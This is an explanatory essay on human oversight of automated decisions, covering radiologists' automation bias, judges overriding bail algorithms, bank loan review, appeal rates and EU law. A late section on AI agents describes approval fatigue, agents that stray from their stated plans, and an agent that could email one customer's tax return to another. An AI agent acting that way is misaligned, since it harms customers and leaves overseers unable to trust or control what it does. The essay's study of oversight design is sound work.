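The answer depends heavily on how rare the disease is. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that a radiologist and an AI each detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women. If all errors were independent, the two would disagree about roughly 960 mammograms, only 19 of them from women with cancer. If a second, equally good radiologist decided the disputed cases, the tree would detect about 54 cancers, compared with 48 for one radiologist alone, and would reduce the number of healthy women called back from 497 to about 72. These numbers are again invented, and they overstate the tree's accuracy, because a tumour that is hard for one reader to see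 is probably hard for the others too.

A screening programme could also use AI to decide which images get one reader and which get two. A trial of such a programme could show whether it finds as many cancers with less work. To show whether a radiologist should look at the image before seeing the AI's result, the trial would also have to vary that order while keeping the number of readers the same.

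## Whether a different reviewer produces a different decision

The experiments on order asked similar people to judge at different moments. To test whether the reviewer matters, the bank would show the electrician's file, with the model's 12% on the screen, to the analyst, the customer adviser and the junior clerk at the same point in the process, and compare their decisions. Researchers have come closest to this test in radiology, where beginners and specialists can read the same images with the same software.

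### Radiologists and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category.

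| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced readers were less than three points apart in accuracy when the system's suggestion was right, but about 26 points apart when it was wrong. Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was, a mistake that could send a healthy woman for further tests.

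The advantage of an experienced reviewer therefore depends on how often the machine errs. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the most experienced group would beat the least experienced by about 9.5 percentage points overall. If the machine erred only 5% of the time and the percentages in the table stayed the same, the gap would shrink to about 4 points. They might change, because people may check a more reliable machine less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to hospitals, where readers use real tools.

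Readers in this experiment always saw a suggestion, so it doesn't show how well each group would have done alone. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% when they saw the false mark. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. With so few readers, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of that last result.

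### Who gains from AI help

These two studies suggest that experience is a good way to choose a reviewer. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found less support for this in a much larger group, in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI predictions. For each of 15 possible findings, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the error was the difference between this and the probability the researchers treated as true.

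Some radiologists improved with AI and others got worse. When Yu and colleagues split them in half by how much they had gained, average error had fallen by 0.47 points in one half and risen by 0.36 in the other. The researchers then tried to predict who would gain, using years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, but they could not. The radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those they expected to gain less improved by 0.09.

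Radiologists' skill didn't predict how much they gained from AI either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the gain on another, because using the same patients for both can make chance variation look like a benefit. When they did use the same patients, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit much more from AI, and the pattern was statistically significant. Suppose a loan officer who usually makes three mistakes in 20 files makes five on a bad day. If the officer gets the software the next morning and makes three, it appears to have helped, but the officer would probably have made about three anyway.

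The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues tested whether experience was related to the average effect of all advice, most of which was roughly right. In Yu and colleagues' data, the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the truth in about 176,000 judgments and more than 80 points off in only 371. In those 371, seeing the prediction increased the radiologists' average error by about 17 points. Experience could protect against such rare mistakes and still barely change the average effect.

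Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who did better alone generally still did better with AI. Those who improve the most with AI aren't necessarily the most accurate when using it. A hospital that wants accurate readings therefore has good reason to choose skilled radiologists, but it can't assume that AI will help them or bring weaker colleagues up to their level.

Results from other studies are equally mixed. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists included the right diagnosis among their three suggestions in 75% of cases without AI and 78% with it. The least experienced readers gained the most, but the overall improvement was small enough to be due to chance. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer*, which pools studies of three-dimensional breast imaging, reports no significant gain for junior or senior readers.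 In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, another pooled analysis, junior clinicians using AI did worse than senior clinicians using it, but only after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with the actual software on realistic cases before deciding who should use it. For the bank, this would mean testing the analyst and the clerk on old files with the model's scores, instead of choosing between them by years of service.

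### Judges who override a risk score

Expert reviewers can make decisions worse when they override an algorithm in real cases. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied such overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their data came from one American city and began in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. At the 10% error rate in the earlier loan example, 50 random overrides would on average correct five outputs and make 45 correct ones wrong.

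The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that they did so because they were more likely to use "private information", relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A business adviser at a German bank told researchers about such an overreaction. The adviser would see nothing wrong with a customer, but a colleague would refuse the loan because the bank had once had a default in the customer's industry.

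Any study of bail has to account for unobserved outcomes. If a judge overrides a recommendation to detain someone, the court later learns whether that person returned for trial, but if the judge overrides a recommendation to release, the defendant stays in jail and nobody learns whether they would have returned. A simple count of outcomes would therefore include only the lenient overrides.

Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods for this problem. Such methods rely on circumstances that resemble a random experiment. To illustrate the general idea with invented numbers, suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges more or less by chance. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 miss court or commit an offence. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 171 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the 200 additional people released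 account for the 66 additional failures. So about two-thirds of the people only the strict judge would detain would neither miss court nor commit an offence if released.

The comparison provides no information about the 100 defendants whom both judges would keep in jail, so any conclusion about them has to rest on assumptions. It is also invalid if the court assigns more dangerous defendants to the strict judge. Banks similarly don't know whether the borrowers they refused would have repaid, and could compare lenient and strict loan officers in the same way if they assigned applications at random.

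A court might want to let only the best tenth of its judges override the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them. Some average judges would rank highly in a given year by luck, so the court would need to rank judges on one set of cases and check the ranking on another, as Yu and colleagues did with radiologists. It would also have to consider why the best judges do better. If it is because they ask defendants about jobs and families, other judges could learn to ask, or a clerk could collect the answers for everyone.

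Reviewers can also differ in whom they treat harshly. In the research Green reviewed, judges often used their discretion in ways that hurt Black defendants, while child welfare staff in Allegheny County used theirs to correct many of an algorithm's errors.

### What shapes a loan officer's influence

Experiments usually give every participant the same screen and the same powers. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) found that in German banks both vary with the job. The study covers consumer loans of up to about a million euros and draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors and people from SCHUFA and the German financial regulator.

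In the process they describe, software compares an applicant's data with the bank's rules and shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. On yellow, the adviser passes the file to a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently of the software. The electrician may therefore be more likely to get a decision from someone with real discretion if the light is yellow.

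Staff can sometimes handle a case outside this process. One adviser told the researchers about a man who had accepted a severance payment and would draw his pension in ten months. The money easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as an applicant with no income. Another interviewee described an employee manually handling a home loan for a couple on parental leave. Züger and colleagues propose adding "special case handling" to the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues listed. They also want more systems to pass uncertain cases to a person, as the yellow light does.

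They identify seven factors that affect what advisers and analysts do. The last column below, which is not from their study, covers how each factor might change if the bank put someone else in the same post.

| Factor | How it might affect a file | With a new person in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with applicants (advisers only) | The adviser asks about an odd income figure | Stays the same |
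| Freedom to decide (analysts only) | The analyst reassesses the whole case | Stays the same |
| Understanding of the scoring system | The officer knows what the score leaves out | May change |
| Incentives | A bonus for low defaults encourages refusals | Stays the same |
| Error culture | The officer fears punishment for departing from the software | Stays the same |
| Experience | The officer quickly sees where to look, or applies an old habit | Changes |
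| View of the profession | The officer trusts human judgment more, or less, than the software | Changes |

Four of the seven would remain if the staff changed, and training could alter one more. The interviews showed a clear need for such training. Managers explained that the software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but some of the staff who used it every day called it AI and overestimated what it could do.

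The study relies on what people in the industry said about their work. It has no data on whether analysts' decisions turned out better than the software's, and bank employees have an interest in saying that experience matters. One expert reported, apparently with approval, that a lender would refuse even a promising applicant if an employee had a bad gut feeling, which would change the decision but not necessarily improve it.

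### Three months of overseeing a chatbot

Even a capable reviewer with enough authority may lose interest. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course, where an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides their ordinary teaching and marking, the tutors had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved.

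The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but the task was repetitive and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also disagreed with one another about what the assistant should do, and sometimes contradicted themselves. One realised they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another.

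In the ninth week, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments and added five features to the tutors' screen. The tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. All but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery at the second workshop than at the first. However, all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so, even though several had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suspect that having some contact made the tutors notice how little they had.

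The researchers conclude that a better screen can reduce boredom but doesn't establish what the assistant should do. Someone in charge of the course has to set that standard. Similarly, if nobody has told the bank's loan officers whether to protect the bank from defaults or protect self-employed applicants from unfair refusals, two conscientious officers can reach opposite decisions on the electrician's file.

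Eight tutors are too few for statistical tests, and they had the new screen for only about three weeks near the end of term, when their other work was increasing. Nobody measured whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so the study supports a claim about the quality of the work but only a guess about the quality of the oversight. The guess is reasonable, because a reviewer who thinks nobody reads the comments has little reason to look hard for errors.

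### What the people affected consider fair

Who makes a decision can also matter to the people it affects, whether or not the choice of decision-maker improves the decision. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants. Each participant read about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's result led directly to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the result and decided whether to send the letter. The descriptions also varied in the type of model and the source of its data.

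Participants rated the civil servant with AI higher than the AI alone on ability, benevolence and integrity. The difference was clearest for ability, and the integrity comparison was unplanned. Benevolence ratings were low even with a person involved, averaging −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.7 for the AI alone. The type of model and the source of the data made no clear difference on their own.

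Participants also rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when a civil servant decided. Their opinions of the decision-maker's ability and integrity statistically accounted for this difference, but that doesn't prove they caused it. The researchers randomly assigned only the descriptions, and someone who liked the arrangement in general may have rated everything about it highly.

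Earlier experiments, including Yurrita's own, had found no such preference for human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the person's role explains the difference. People in the earlier scenarios mostly supervised a machine that made the decisions, while the civil servant in the new one made the decision with a machine's advice. If this is right, telling the electrician that "a human monitors our system" may reassure her less than telling her that an officer considered her application.

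None of this shows that the civil servant would find more illegal rentals or accuse fewer innocent owners. Participants only read a description, which would be just as true of a civil servant who spent eight seconds on each file. Perceived fairness and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. If a court took overrides away from the 90% of judges who use them badly, its decisions would be more accurate, but defendants might well consider the process less fair. The experiment also compared having a person involved with having no one, so it doesn't show whether the bank's applicants would prefer an analyst to a clerk.

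### What a job title stands for

When the bank's analysts correct more errors than its clerks, they may be better at the job, but they may also have more time, more authority and less to fear from a mistake. Cases where the person stayed the same and something else changed help separate these explanations.

In many parts of the United States, judges have to win elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, examined what happens when a competitive election approaches. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual practice shortly after the vote. Their skill is unlikely to have changed within weeks, so public pressure is the likelier cause. Misconduct before trial changed little, which suggests that the judges had become more cautious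 but not more accurate.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar effect in Kentucky. The study used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation may reduce a judge's liability for a mistake, because the judge can share the blame with the algorithm if a release goes wrong. Because the study measures judges' decisions, which the court always records, its result doesn't depend on knowing what the defendants would have done, but it also doesn't show whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones.

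If a recommendation can change a judge's decisions this much, differences between two courts may come more from their software than from their judges. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes four arrangements that Albright distinguishes. The judge receives no information from an algorithm, a prediction, or a prediction with a recommendation, or the algorithm's rules dictate the outcome. A judge who seems independent in a court that provides only predictions might seem deferential in one that adds recommendations.

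The radiology experiments isolate the reviewer's effect better, since everyone read the same images under similar conditions. But experience comes with other differences. People who read scans badly may leave the profession early, so experienced readers may have been more talented from the start. In that case, another ten years of practice would not make all the inexperienced readers as hard to mislead.

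A bank could separate skill from working conditions by having analysts and clerks swap conditions for a few weeks. Suppose that analysts normally have 20 minutes for a file and clerks have three, and that the bank measures what share of the model's errors each group corrects. (The figures are invented.)

| | 20 minutes per file | 3 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 60% | 30% |
| Clerks | 45% | 20% |

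In their normal jobs, analysts correct 60% of errors and clerks correct 20%. When both have the same time per file, this 40-point gap shrinks to 15 points at 20 minutes and 10 points at three minutes. If the bank compared the two jobs only as they are, it would probably try to hire more analysts, although giving the clerks 20 minutes per file would close 25 of the 40 points. The bank could test authority and bonuses in the same way. It would also need to count harmful overrides, since people with more time can find more reasons to change a sound decision.

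## Whether a later intervention can still change the outcome

A reviewer's ability to change the outcome depends partly on what has already happened when the review starts and whether anyone can undo it. An analyst with 20 minutes for the electrician's file and full authority to approve her loan can do little for her if the file arrives a month after the refusal, when the van is no longer available.

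An officer who has to approve each refusal can still choose any outcome the process allows, but this delays every applicant, including those whose outputs were right. An officer with only a veto delays fewer people but has to notice a mistake in time. A complaints handler can reverse the refusal, correct the data or pay compensation, but cannot recover the month the electrician lost.

A later intervention can reverse a decision but may not undo its effects. A platform can restore a deleted post in seconds, but a post about Sunday's election is of little use if it is restored on Monday. A welfare office can repay withheld benefits with interest, but a tenant who missed the rent in the meantime may already have lost the flat.

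### The case for live oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argues for intervening while the system runs. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025) describes this real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still examine the system's behaviour and step in before an output takes effect. Oversight before deployment can't deal with a particular case, and review after the output takes effect may be too late to change the outcome.

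The EDPS applies this reasoning to sampling, in which staff check a selection of decisions because they cannot check them all. The organisation has usually carried out these decisions already, so the people affected may have been harmed before anyone finds the mistake. People outside the sample may never learn of a mistake, which is particularly unfair if the system does badly with a small group that the sample barely includes. The EDPS accepts that sampling may be the only practical option where volumes are high. It recommends representative samples, closer checks on risky or uncertain cases, and a way to report the findings to the people who maintain the system.

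Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows the danger of correcting mistakes late. According to the EDPS, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax office data, and a discrepancy often led to a debt notice without adequate human oversight. Recipients who disagreed had to dispute the debt when the government was already demanding the money. Someone who paid immediately to avoid trouble might never have found out that the demand was wrong.

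But Robodebt also shows that live oversight can fail. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop false demands in time, but this made little difference. The EDPS reports that many processed the notices without a proper review because management cared more about volume than accuracy. The EDPS therefore doesn't claim that early review is enough. It also points out that even real-time review can come after some of the harm, for example when police stop and search someone whom a system has picked out and release them once an officer has looked at the case.

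### The case for waiting until someone objects

Reviewing every case leaves little time for each one. If the refusals went out immediately and four applicants objected, the officer who had seven and a half minutes for each of forty files could spend an hour and a quarter on each complaint.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (2021), Clyde argues that human review can never keep up with automated decisions. An organisation with enough workers to examine every decision properly, he writes, would not need the machine, because those workers could make the decisions themselves. Clyde uses this argument against human review in general, but it is weaker against review on request, because most cases then never need a reviewer.

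A complaint also gives the reviewer new information. Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the model's own data and could not pick out its large errors. In her complaint, the electrician would tell the officer about her signed contract, which might be the information the model lacked. An officer who read her file before the refusal went out might have had no reason to ask about a contract.

An organisation that reviews decisions only after a complaint depends on the people it has harmed to find its mistakes. They have to know they can complain, have the time and confidence to do it, and still have something to gain. A bank could give priority to complaints and also check a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested.

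### Review on complaint in EU law

EU law provides for later review in several places, including the electrician's right under Article 22(3) of the GDPR to ask for human intervention after an automated refusal. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto compare this right with two rules for online platforms.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms deal with content and users. A platform may delete a post or suspend an account automatically, but if the user complains, Article 20(6) requires "appropriately qualified staff" to be involved in handling the complaint. Article 17 of the EU's Copyright Directive similarly requires human review when an uploader disputes a platform's decision on copyright grounds. Under both rules, a person might not be involved until after the platform has made its initial decision.

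Schwemer and Koivisto note that requiring a person at the complaint stage implies that a platform may automate everything before it. The GDPR, by contrast, restricts solely automated decisions. Schwemer and Koivisto doubt that review after an automated removal is enough to correct errors or prevent harm. They also ask why a person's intervention should make an automated decision legitimate, and whether the person's role is to correct mistakes or only to be present.

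The EU's Court of Justice has held that safeguards for fundamental rights are even more necessary when an automated process interferes with those rights. That principle doesn't settle whether the safeguard should operate before or after the decision. A good complaints procedure may be enough when a platform deletes a holiday photo, but a week's suspension can do lasting damage to a seller whose account is their only source of income, even if the platform then apologises.

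### How many errors appeals can correct

Suppose 10% of the people a system wrongly refuses appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. Appeals then correct 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of the errors. Out of 1,000 people wrongly refused, 80 get the decision reversed, 20 appeal and lose, and 900 never appeal. Reviewers who made no mistakes would help only the 20 who lost. If twice as many people appealed and the success rate stayed the same, another 80 decisions would be reversed, so the organisation would correct more errors by making appeals easier than by improving its reviewers.

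Figures from American health insurance are roughly this size. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Insurers increasingly use software for this, but the published figures combine decisions by software and by staff, so they show how appeals work but not how well the software performs.

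*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. That is about 380,000 reversals, or 9.3% of all refusals. KFF points out that these patients may have waited for treatment the insurer eventually accepted as necessary, and that the delay may have harmed their health.

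Even fewer people appeal when they have insurance bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment that these patients had already received, so a wrong refusal leaves them with a debt instead of delaying their care. Insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 263,000 of these, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of the refusals they reconsidered.

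Many patients do not know that they can take a dispute beyond their insurer. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with insurance from marketplaces such as HealthCare.gov, 34% knew about this right. Others may decide that a small bill isn't worth disputing, which is sensible for them but leaves the insurer's mistake uncorrected.

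### Appeals against content removals

Users of online platforms contest far more decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), they appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the platforms' reports on a personal blog, gives a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, including partial reversals. The platforms reported these results themselves, and a few large companies account for most of the complaints.

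A user whose appeal a platform rejects can complain to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, Courthouse News reports. Even allowing for other such bodies, this is tiny compared with the roughly 115 million appeals that platforms rejected in two years. The centre found that platforms had wrongly deleted some posts and wrongly left up some hateful ones. A person insulted by a post has good reason to complain if it stays up, whereas a borrower has no such reason to challenge a loan that was wrongly approved.

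Outside reviewers may also lack the evidence they need. YouTube did not give the centre the original content in disputed cases, so the centre's reviewers had to rely on links from users. A reviewer who cannot see a deleted video has little basis for judging whether the platform should have deleted it. YouTube told Courthouse News that the centre did not have the privacy safeguards needed for sharing such data.

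The European Commission has also looked at how hard it is to complain. The law firm RPC, in *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), interprets the Commission's preliminary findings as a signal that accessible appeals are a core duty. Platforms that do not meet this duty risk fines of up to 6% of their global revenue.

An appeal can succeed without anyone reconsidering the case. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with material from copyright owners, who can then claim a video. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims and won over 65% of the disputes, typically because the claimant gave up the claim or did not reply in time. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant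 reviews the dispute and that the claim expires after 30 days without a response. Some uploaders therefore win without anyone examining their argument, and a valid claim can lapse because the claimant missed the deadline.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case, a helpful doctor or a lot to lose probably do so more often. An 80% success rate on appeal therefore doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong. The invented figures below show how little we can infer from the success rate. Two banks each refuse 1,000 applicants. At both, 10% of the wrongly refused appeal and 80% of those win, while everyone else who appeals loses.

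| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 400 |
| Appeals from wrongly refused applicants | 10 | 40 |
| Appeals from rightly refused applicants | 2 | 8 |
| Successful appeals | 8 | 32 |
| Success rate | 67% | 67% |

Bank B makes four times as many mistakes as Bank A, but appeals succeed at the same rate at both banks. The rate would also change if the number of mistakes stayed the same but more rightly refused applicants appealed. If 20 of them appealed at Bank A instead of two, its success rate would fall to 27%.

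In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 9.3% of all refusals on appeal, and nobody appealed 88.5%. The share that an appeal would have reversed could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unappealed refusals would have been upheld, to 97.8%, if all of them would have been reversed.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), used a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts examined the refusals, and doctors read the medical records in some of the cases. From this sample, the inspector general estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Yet in 2019, as in the other years that KFF studied, insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the refusals that people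 contested.

These figures support the case for review on request. A reviewer reading refusals at random would have found about one in eight to be wrong, while appeal reviewers reversed about four in five. Part of that gap may come from documents that arrived only with the appeal. A refusal for missing paperwork can be right when the insurer issues it but no longer right once the paperwork arrives, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewer corrected a mistake by the insurer or a doctor's failure to send the documents.

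Appeals also miss many wrong refusals. People contested 7.5% of refusals in 2019, so insurers reversed about 6% of all refusals on appeal. Even if every reversal fixed a real mistake, appeals would have corrected only about half of the 13% that were wrong. The comparison is rough because the sample covered one week and the largest insurers, but it suggests that patients with good cases appealed more often than others, and that many of them still didn't appeal.

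Success rates also depend on the kind of treatment. In June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after hospital. The 19 insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The inspector general was worried about the refusals that nobody had contested. For the same insurers in the same month, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* (HHS OIG) reports reversal rates of 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. The rate for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. An insurer with a low rate may make better first decisions or may be less willing to change its decisions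 on appeal.

The next stage of review may influence the current one. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of contested refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in the privately managed plans of Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes) and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully the first time. (The 67% covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show a fall from the 80.7% of 2024.)

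### Approving, watching or limiting an AI agent

An AI agent can make many decisions during a single task, so a person can intervene before one decision but after another. Suppose the bank has an agent that reads the electrician's application, asks her for documents, looks up her credit history, writes a refusal and sends it. An officer could approve each step, watch the agent and interrupt it, or set limits in advance, such as a rule that it may never send a refusal by itself.

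When a person has to approve each step, nothing happens without their consent, but they may not judge each step well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Judging a step is also difficult because the user has to remember what the agent has already done, understand its plan and foresee what the step might cause, while trying to get their own work done.

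Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent may not follow its plan, so a person who approves the plan may not have approved what the agent does later. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that relying on agents for a long time can weaken the skills needed to check them. Their position paper draws on research into several kinds of automation, and they say the evidence that this applies to agents is still emerging.

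Watching avoids the constant requests, but the agent can produce text and actions faster than anyone can read them. The agent may have finished step 15 while the officer is still reading about step 12. Interrupting it then prevents step 16 but doesn't undo the first 15. The officer is therefore monitoring the task live but reviewing each completed step after the fact. The delay may not matter if the agent has only drafted a letter, but Mitchell and colleagues list actions that are much harder to reverse, such as deleting files, making unauthorised payments and publishing private data. The officer may also stop paying attention, as the safety driver in the Uber test car did, and miss the moment to intervene.

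Limits set beforehand work without anyone watching, but someone has to foresee the danger. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, because agents are meant to choose their own steps. Two permitted steps can be harmful together. For example, the bank might let its agent read customers' tax returns and send emails, without realizing that the agent could email one customer's return to another.

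*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent works alone until it meets a condition that requires a person, such as a large payment, low confidence or an unusual case. The design also specifies who should respond (a manager or a compliance officer, for example), what that person may do and how the request reaches them. Urgent requests might go by text message and routine ones by email. The person's role may be to approve the action, add information or only monitor. One shared system handles these requests for all of an organisation's agents, so they all follow the same rules.

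An invented example shows what the bank would gain and lose by asking for approval less often. Over ten days, its agent takes 2,000 steps, of which 200 cannot be undone. It gets 2% of each kind wrong, making four irreversible mistakes and 36 reversible ones. If an officer has to approve all 2,000 steps and, being tired, catches only 30% of the mistakes, about three irreversible mistakes and 25 reversible ones get through. If the officer approves only the 200 irreversible steps and catches 80% of the mistakes, about one irreversible mistake gets through, along with all 36 reversible ones. The second arrangement is better if mistakes are easy to undo and someone notices them in time, but worse if the reversible ones pile up unnoticed.

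Cheng and Cheng suggest adjusting the conditions as experience accumulates. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate them safely, and if people often override the agent, it may need tighter limits. But approval fatigue would also produce a long record of approvals. An organisation that took this record as evidence that the agent was reliable could remove the check from the steps its staff had stopped examining.

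A method used in airport security could help show whether a reviewer is checking requests or approving them by routine. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A bank could similarly plant harmless but plainly wrong requests among the real ones its agent sends to an officer for approval. If the officer approved those too, the previous thousand approvals would be no reason to let the agent work alone.

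## Who is held responsible, and whether this follows the point of intervention

When an officer approves a request that the bank's agent should never have made, the log records the officer's name, but probably not who decided that one tired person should approve 200 requests a day. The officer is the easiest person to blame because they acted last and could have said no, but other people may have had more influence on the result.

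### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so the aircraft handed control to the pilots and switched off its usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The remedy is to push the nose down, but one pilot pulled it up. Elish accepts that the crew should have had the knowledge and time to push it down.

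But the aircraft's design made the mistake harder to recognise. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, so one pushed while the other pulled. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up on this model and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

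The French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. According to Elish, certification encourages this focus on the pilot, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned.

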